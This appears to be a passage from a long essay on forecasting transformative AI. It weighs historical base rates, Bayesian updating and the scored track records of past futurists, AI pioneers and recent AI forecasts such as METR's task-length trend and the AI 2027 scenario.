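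It takes much less proof to show that AI will transform the economy than to show that this is the most important century, because even if AI brought another change as large as the Industrial Revolution, larger ones could follow. Karnofsky gives transformative AI a chance of more than 10 per cent by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Davidson's central estimates for AGI by the same years are 8, 13 and 20 per cent. Karnofsky calls these lower than his own "but not much lower", which is fair for 2036 but not for the later dates.

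Fisher and Severini think people who expect transformation have a lot to prove, namely that machine intelligence is possible, that we could recognise it, that history has worked in much the same way over the long run, and that technology will go on improving exponentially. They also divide both transformationalists and skeptics into "strong" and "weak". Kurzweil is a strong transformationalist because he considers the outcome inevitable, and Bostrom is a weak one. Strong skeptics, including Boden and Acemoglu, distrust all long-range forecasts. Modis is a weak skeptic because he accepts that long-run data can support a forecast.

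This classification helps explain why the choice of time frame is hard to settle. Acemoglu looks no more than ten years ahead, while Kurzweil starts his trend at the Big Bang. Fisher and Severini observe that researchers have no shared method for studying such long periods, and that most academics have avoided the subject. A forecaster deciding whether to count 15 decades or 3,000 centuries therefore has no standard practice to follow. Fisher and Severini say that such questions cannot be answered with scientific proof. Even if that is true, forecasters can state what each choice assumes, and some of those assumptions are easier to defend than others.

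Their list of requirements fits Kurzweil's argument better than it fits the arguments of economists such as Erdil and Besiroglu. The argument that AI could do people's work does not require history to have followed one pattern since the Stone Age, and it requires AI to improve only until it can do that work. Skeptics who forecast 2 per cent growth also make assumptions that they need to defend.

Fisher and Severini also warn that belief in AGI can help bring it about, because companies and governments that think it is inevitable will race to build it first. Laplace's rule cannot account for this, since it treats the chance of success as fixed whatever people believe.

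### Whether AI can always be the exception

Critics of warnings about AI complain that the forecasters making them can dismiss any historical base rate by imagining an AI powerful enough to be an exception. If someone points out that rulers controlled unwilling populations for thousands of years, these forecasters reply that a superintelligent machine would be far more capable than any rebel. If someone points to a shortage of chips, they reply that a clever enough system would find a way around it. No observation of today's AI could count against such forecasts, the critics say, because they concern a system that does not exist yet. The critics think this is why well-informed people who share the same facts can put the risk at 1 per cent or at 50 per cent.

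They add that historians still disagree about what ended slavery, and economists about how much the internet added to output, even though both have plenty of records. If past events are this hard to explain, predictions based on reasoning alone about an unprecedented machine should be much less reliable.

Defenders of the reasoning agree that earlier technologies are a fairly good guide to how AI will spread through the economy. But they think it would be odd to conclude that AI will never do all intellectual work just because electricity and television never did. Nobody could clearly explain how television might replace an accountant, whereas people can explain how AI might. Where history offers little evidence, they see no better option than to reason about causes and stay humble about the result.

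The complaint is strongest when the imagined system has no stated limits, because an argument that would work against every objection provides no information. It is weaker against an argument with stated conditions. For example, the claim that AI workers would speed up growth fails if those workers cost too much or if the remaining human tasks are hard enough to replace, and people can eventually measure both.

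### How strong the evidence has to be

Bayes' theorem shows how far evidence of a mechanism should move a forecaster from her starting estimate. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if a break is coming ÷ chance of it if not)

Suppose AI companies report that AI is making their research much faster, and that we would see such reports in 80 per cent of futures with a break by 2050 and 20 per cent of futures without one. The reports are then four times as likely if a break is coming, so seeing them multiplies the odds of a break by four. The table applies this to the four starting estimates from the rule of succession. The last column shows how large the multiplier would have to be to raise the chance of a break to 50 per cent.

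| Starting chance by 2050 | After evidence four times as likely with a break | Needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 38% | 7 times |
| 10% | 31% | 9 times |
| 0.7% | 2.8% | 140 times |
| 0.02% | 0.1% | 4,200 times |

A forecaster who starts at 10 per cent should therefore take such reports very seriously, while one who starts at 0.02 per cent can accept the same reports and still ignore the possibility for most purposes. Moving from Davidson's 13 per cent for 2060 to Karnofsky's 50 per cent also means multiplying the odds by about seven, and good evidence about AI progress could plausibly justify that.

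A factor of 140 is much harder to reach. Four independent pieces of evidence that each multiply the odds by four would be enough, since together they multiply them by 256. But four reports from companies that use similar models and have similar reasons to boast are not independent. And if clever people can produce an equally persuasive argument for one in ten of the breaks that never come, hearing such an argument should multiply the odds by ten at most, which would raise a probability of 0.7 per cent to about 7 per cent.

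The forecaster must also avoid counting the same consideration twice. If she measured time in doublings because she thinks growth feeds on itself, her 10 per cent estimate already includes part of the case for a break. She can still adjust it for what she learns about AI itself, but she should not raise it again on the grounds that growth feeds on itself.

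## How past forecasts of continuity and upheaval turned out

The more often persuasive arguments for a break with the past have misled people, the less weight forecasters should give to new ones. Many old forecasts can now be checked. Some people expected technology to transform the world by a date that has since passed, while others expected a technology to level off, but it kept spreading. On the whole, forecasters seem to have been better at predicting what machines would be able to do than when they would do it or what difference it would make.

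### Upheavals that came late or not at all

The American historian Henry Adams thought he had found a law of progress. In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), he measured progress by the power people got from coal, which he said had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked this by halving the 30,000 horsepower of a 1905 ocean steamer for every ten years back to 1835, which gave 234 horsepower, a figure he considered accurate enough. At this rate, he wrote, every American who lived into the year 2000 would know how to control unlimited power. Fisher and Severini quote a 1909 essay in which he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

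If coal power had kept doubling every ten years, people would have had about 1,000 times as much of it in 2000 as in 1900. They had far less, and the world economy grew by only a few per cent in 2025. Adams's law, like von Foerster's population curve, described a period of acceleration well but failed when the acceleration stopped.

Hudson Institute's *Our Singular Century* judges Adams more favorably. It says he expected the gap between pure thought and the material world to close around 2025, and that ChatGPT fulfilled his prediction a few years early. But that prediction is vague enough to fit almost any impressive invention. Adams was wrong about the speed of progress, the part of his forecast that can be checked.

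Early AI researchers gave more precise dates. In a 1957 lecture quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn and Create Arrived* (2020), Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them. A computer first beat the world chess champion in a match in 1997, 40 years after the lecture. According to *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, Simon noted that he had been off by a factor of four.

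In an email exchange with Rapaport, Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). He was right that a machine would one day win, but his forecast would have badly misled anyone who relied on it to plan for 1967.

Simon also predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work that a man can do. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, dates this prediction to 1965, while Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early AI forecasts to their sources, dates it to 1960. Either way, the deadline had passed by 1985. But in the original text, Simon expected people to keep many jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face, because machines would have less of an advantage there. He was therefore much better at forecasting employment than machines' abilities.

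I. J. Good, who predicted an intelligence explosion, pushed his forecast later over time. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which put it between 1972 and 1989. By 1970 his estimate for a machine far more intelligent than people was about 1994, give or take ten years. His central date had moved from 1979 to 1994, or 15 years later, in the space of 11 years. A forecast date can reasonably move later as time passes without success, but a shift longer than the time elapsed suggests that the problem keeps turning out to be harder than expected.

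### Changes that people underestimated

Forecasts of stability have failed too. Adams recalled that two generations of thinkers, including John Stuart Mill, had expected a stationary period to follow the burst of new steam power. He wrote that people who were already old in the 1840s died believing this, while coal output kept rising.

Theodore Modis made a similar mistake in 2005, when he fitted an S-curve to the share of people online and concluded that it would level off at around 72 per cent. Fisher and Severini put the US figure at about 92 per cent and still rising. Modis had called his forecast notional and accepted that new data could change the curve.

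The formula for an S-curve shows why its ceiling is hard to predict:

share online = *M* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

*M* is the ceiling, *k* sets the speed and *t*₀ is the midpoint. Long before the midpoint, the curve is almost the same as *M* × e^(*k*(*t* − *t*₀)). A high ceiling with a late midpoint can then produce almost the same figures as a low ceiling with an early one, so forecasters cannot tell them apart from early data. They can with later data, but by then they can easily mistake a temporary slowdown for the ceiling.

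The economist Paul Krugman predicted in 1998 that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. Hardly anyone would defend that prediction now, although economists still disagree about how much the internet added to output. Someone who simply assumed the internet would keep spreading would have done better than either Modis or Krugman.

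### Why famous failures are not a sample

People often quote Simon to argue that AI forecasts are always too optimistic, and Krugman to argue that sceptics always underestimate new technology. Both forecasts became famous examples because they were wrong. Suppose people made 1,000 forecasts and half came true. If people still repeat one in ten of the failures but only one in fifty of the successes, 50 of the 60 forecasts they repeat will be failures. A reader who knew only those 60 would think forecasters are wrong five times out of six, when they were actually wrong half the time.

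*Overly Optimistic AI Predictions* is a list of this kind. It includes Simon's forecasts and a 1967 claim by Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research, that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. The list is accurate enough about these cases, but it leaves out forecasts that were right or too cautious, so it cannot show how often optimists are wrong.

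One of the best-known failed forecasts may never have been made. In 1970, Life magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine would match the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser found other plain errors in the article, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald", and he thinks people commonly exaggerate the hype of the period.

Less famous researchers were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 per cent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years and 42 per cent in more than 50. By 2022, only the largest group had not been proved wrong.

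Researchers who collect old AI forecasts do not get a representative sample. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of the forecasts in one widely used collection came from just three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a near-term possibility. Many had learned from the field's early mistakes, but the later views of those who stopped making predictions cannot be scored.

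### What happens when someone scores the whole list

A fairer test is to score everything a forecaster predicted. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed the list with the help of eight experts, who rated each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. About 45 per cent of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which Albright counted as accurate.

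The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, the use of computers throughout business and satellite broadcasts to people's homes. The worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. About 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, a far higher share than in any other field.

Kahn and Wiener seem to have been much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates, which is ambiguous. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, inferred their confidence from a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener called those even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or a 17 to 83 per cent chance. This implies a chance above 83 per cent for each of the 100 likelier innovations,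 so at least 83 should have come true, but only about 45 did. By comparison, untrained people who say they are 90 per cent sure of an answer to a general-knowledge question are right 70 to 80 per cent of the time.

Muehlhauser warns that the 45 per cent is hard to interpret. Many forecasts were vague, so the experts often disagreed about them. Nobody in 1967 asked other specialists to assess the same list, so we can't tell whether a typical engineer of the time would have done better or worse.

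Kahn and Wiener's errors are also a problem for the stability heuristic. In *The future is not what it used to be*, Kay (1998) argues that someone in 1966 who projected the historical pace of progress in materials, transport, medicines and lifestyles would have expected far more change than occurred, and would have expected too little only in electronics. He says the Hudson Institute projected progress in this way. So people can assume that the recent rate of change will continue and still predict upheavals that never come. A forecaster who extends past trends to AI has to decide whether its effects will keep to the pace of electronics or slow to that of transport and medicine when it is used in those fields.

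### Three science fiction writers and a much stricter judge

The economist Tyler Cowen has asked how good past thinkers were at predicting the future, and warned against looking only at people who became famous for being right. Karnofsky took up this question because people often raise it against his own forecasts about AI. In *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022), he reports the results of a review he commissioned from the research firm Arb Research. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they were known as the "Big Three" of science fiction and were admired for their stories rather than their predictions.

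Arb's researchers gathered 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and searched them for predictions. They and their contractors scored hundreds of the predictions for accuracy and difficulty. The easiest were already common knowledge when the writer made them, while the hardest had no existing trend to support them. Karnofsky looked only at predictions for 30 or more years ahead.

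About half of Asimov's and Clarke's predictions were correct, compared with roughly 35 per cent of Heinlein's. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that people in 2014 would use the screen of a phone to study documents and photographs. He also expected visitors to the 2014 World's Fair to watch ballet inside a transparent, life-size 3-D television, which Arb counted as wrong. Some of Heinlein's correct predictions were very easy, such as that there would be no time travel.

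Karnofsky thinks that Asimov did impressively well, Heinlein did badly and the three together did fine. He concedes that he has no clear standard for "fine", and someone who disagrees with his forecasts about AI could reasonably be less generous. The scores also depend on how the judges interpret old predictions. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that a giant electronic "brain" would control all aircraft across a continent. Arb first marked this as correct because planes now have autopilots, but changed the score to ambiguous after a reader objected.

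In *Futurist predictions*, Luu scored a different set of forecasters and gave them far lower scores. He started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, including Kurzweil, the physicist Michio Kaku and the business speaker Patrick Dixon.

| Forecaster | Scored by | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener, computers and communication | Albright | about 80% |
| Kahn and Wiener, all 100 forecasts | Albright | about 45% |
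| Asimov | Arb Research | about 50% |
| Clarke | Arb Research | about 50% |
| Heinlein | Arb Research | about 35% |
| Dixon | Luu | 10% |
| Kurzweil | Luu | 7% |
| Kaku | Luu | 3% |

These figures do not give a reliable ranking, because the judges differed and so did the difficulty of the predictions. Kurzweil's score, for example, depends heavily on the judge. A widely shared article credits him with 86 per cent accuracy, but Luu got 7 per cent when he checked the list of predictions it cites.

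Luu's explanation of Kurzweil's error is more useful than the percentage. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy annually, and that within ten years it would add more than a year annually, so people's remaining life expectancy would stop shrinking as they aged. Luu points out that life expectancy was actually rising by about 0.2 years annually in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up. Kurzweil had rounded up a roughly steady trend and then assumed it would accelerate. By 2016 he had moved the predicted date to 2029.

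Cautious forecasters can score very well. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100 per cent, mostly for conservative predictions and for taking the other side of bad bets. He admits he picked Caplan and the other accurate forecasters from memory, so they are not a fair sample. Like the rock labelled "there are no robbers", a forecaster with a perfect score could still miss a rare break from the past.

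### Recent forecasts about AI

Forecasts made since 2022 are easier to score because forecasters usually gave dates and probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 that included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in contests such as Tetlock's. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on other tests, which is more significant than a single miss would be.

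Experts may still be making the same mistake. The institute now surveys a regular panel, and it reported in 2026 that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. In its April and May 2026 survey, the median expert expected AGI in 2050, if it arrives this century. It is too early to check that forecast, and underestimating test results does not prove that the experts expect AGI too late.

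Extending a trend also produced a forecast that was too low in one important case. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the length of task that each AI model can complete with a 50% success rate. Between 2019 and 2025, this length doubled about every seven months. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, could manage tasks that take a person about an hour. Extending the seven-month trend from there would have given a forecast of 3.3 hours for February 2026. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was about 12 hours.

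In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. In March it corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Cutting the 12-hour estimate by a fifth would still leave it at almost three times the forecast. The newest models are harder to measure because METR has too few very long tasks, and it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable. A model that succeeds half the time may be too unreliable for many jobs, so a 12-hour result does not mean it can replace a worker for 12 hours.

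The AI Futures Project made the opposite error. When it graded the 2025 predictions in its own scenario, *AI 2027*, it found that AI had progressed at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure it later revised to "more like 75%". If progress continued at either pace, an event that the scenario places in October 2027, 30 months after its publication, would instead happen in early 2029 at the lower pace or the summer of 2028 at the higher one. That error is small compared with Simon's factor of four, but the group graded itself, and the predicted dates of the scenario's most dramatic events had not yet arrived.

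Between August 2025 and July 2026, the community forecast for "weakly general AI" on the forecasting site Metaculus moved later, to August 2028, even though AI improved quickly over that period. The question requires one system to pass several specific tests, including a conversation test and an old video game, so the date partly depends on whether anyone runs them. Still, people can be surprised by how well AI does on individual tests while becoming less optimistic about when a single system will pass them all.

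### Being right about the machine and wrong about its effects

The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018) describes how the historian Jill Lepore revisited a 1968 book of predictions for 2018. She found that most of the machines its contributors expected had been invented, but that most of these had consequences "wildly different" from the ones predicted.

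Part of the reason is that people don't always want what engineers can build. Kay observed in 1998 that automated grocery and department stores were technically feasible but unpopular. Forecasters also tend to assume that a machine with one impressive ability will have others. Early AI researchers believed that a program that played great chess would have reached the core of human intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue fulfilled Simon's prediction of a computer chess champion when it beat Garry Kasparov, but it could not do much besides play chess. It relied so heavily on computing power that John McCarthy, another founder of the field, was disappointed.

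A forecaster should therefore estimate the chance that AI gains a capability separately from the chance that the capability has a given effect. Suppose she gives an 80 per cent chance that AI will be able to do a certain kind of office work by 2035, and a 50 per cent chance that, if so, firms will have reorganised around it by then. Multiplying these gives a 40 per cent chance of reorganisation. If faster progress on tests raises her estimate for the capability to 95 per cent, the chance of reorganisation rises only to about 48 per cent. It would rise much further if she learned that firms were already changing how they work.

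Recent forecasting errors about AI mostly concern its capabilities, and forecasts of its economic effects have hardly been tested. Acemoglu's low estimate of AI's contribution to productivity covers the ten years from 2024, so economists cannot fully check it until about 2034. Even then, they will have to separate AI's contribution from other influences on productivity in those years.
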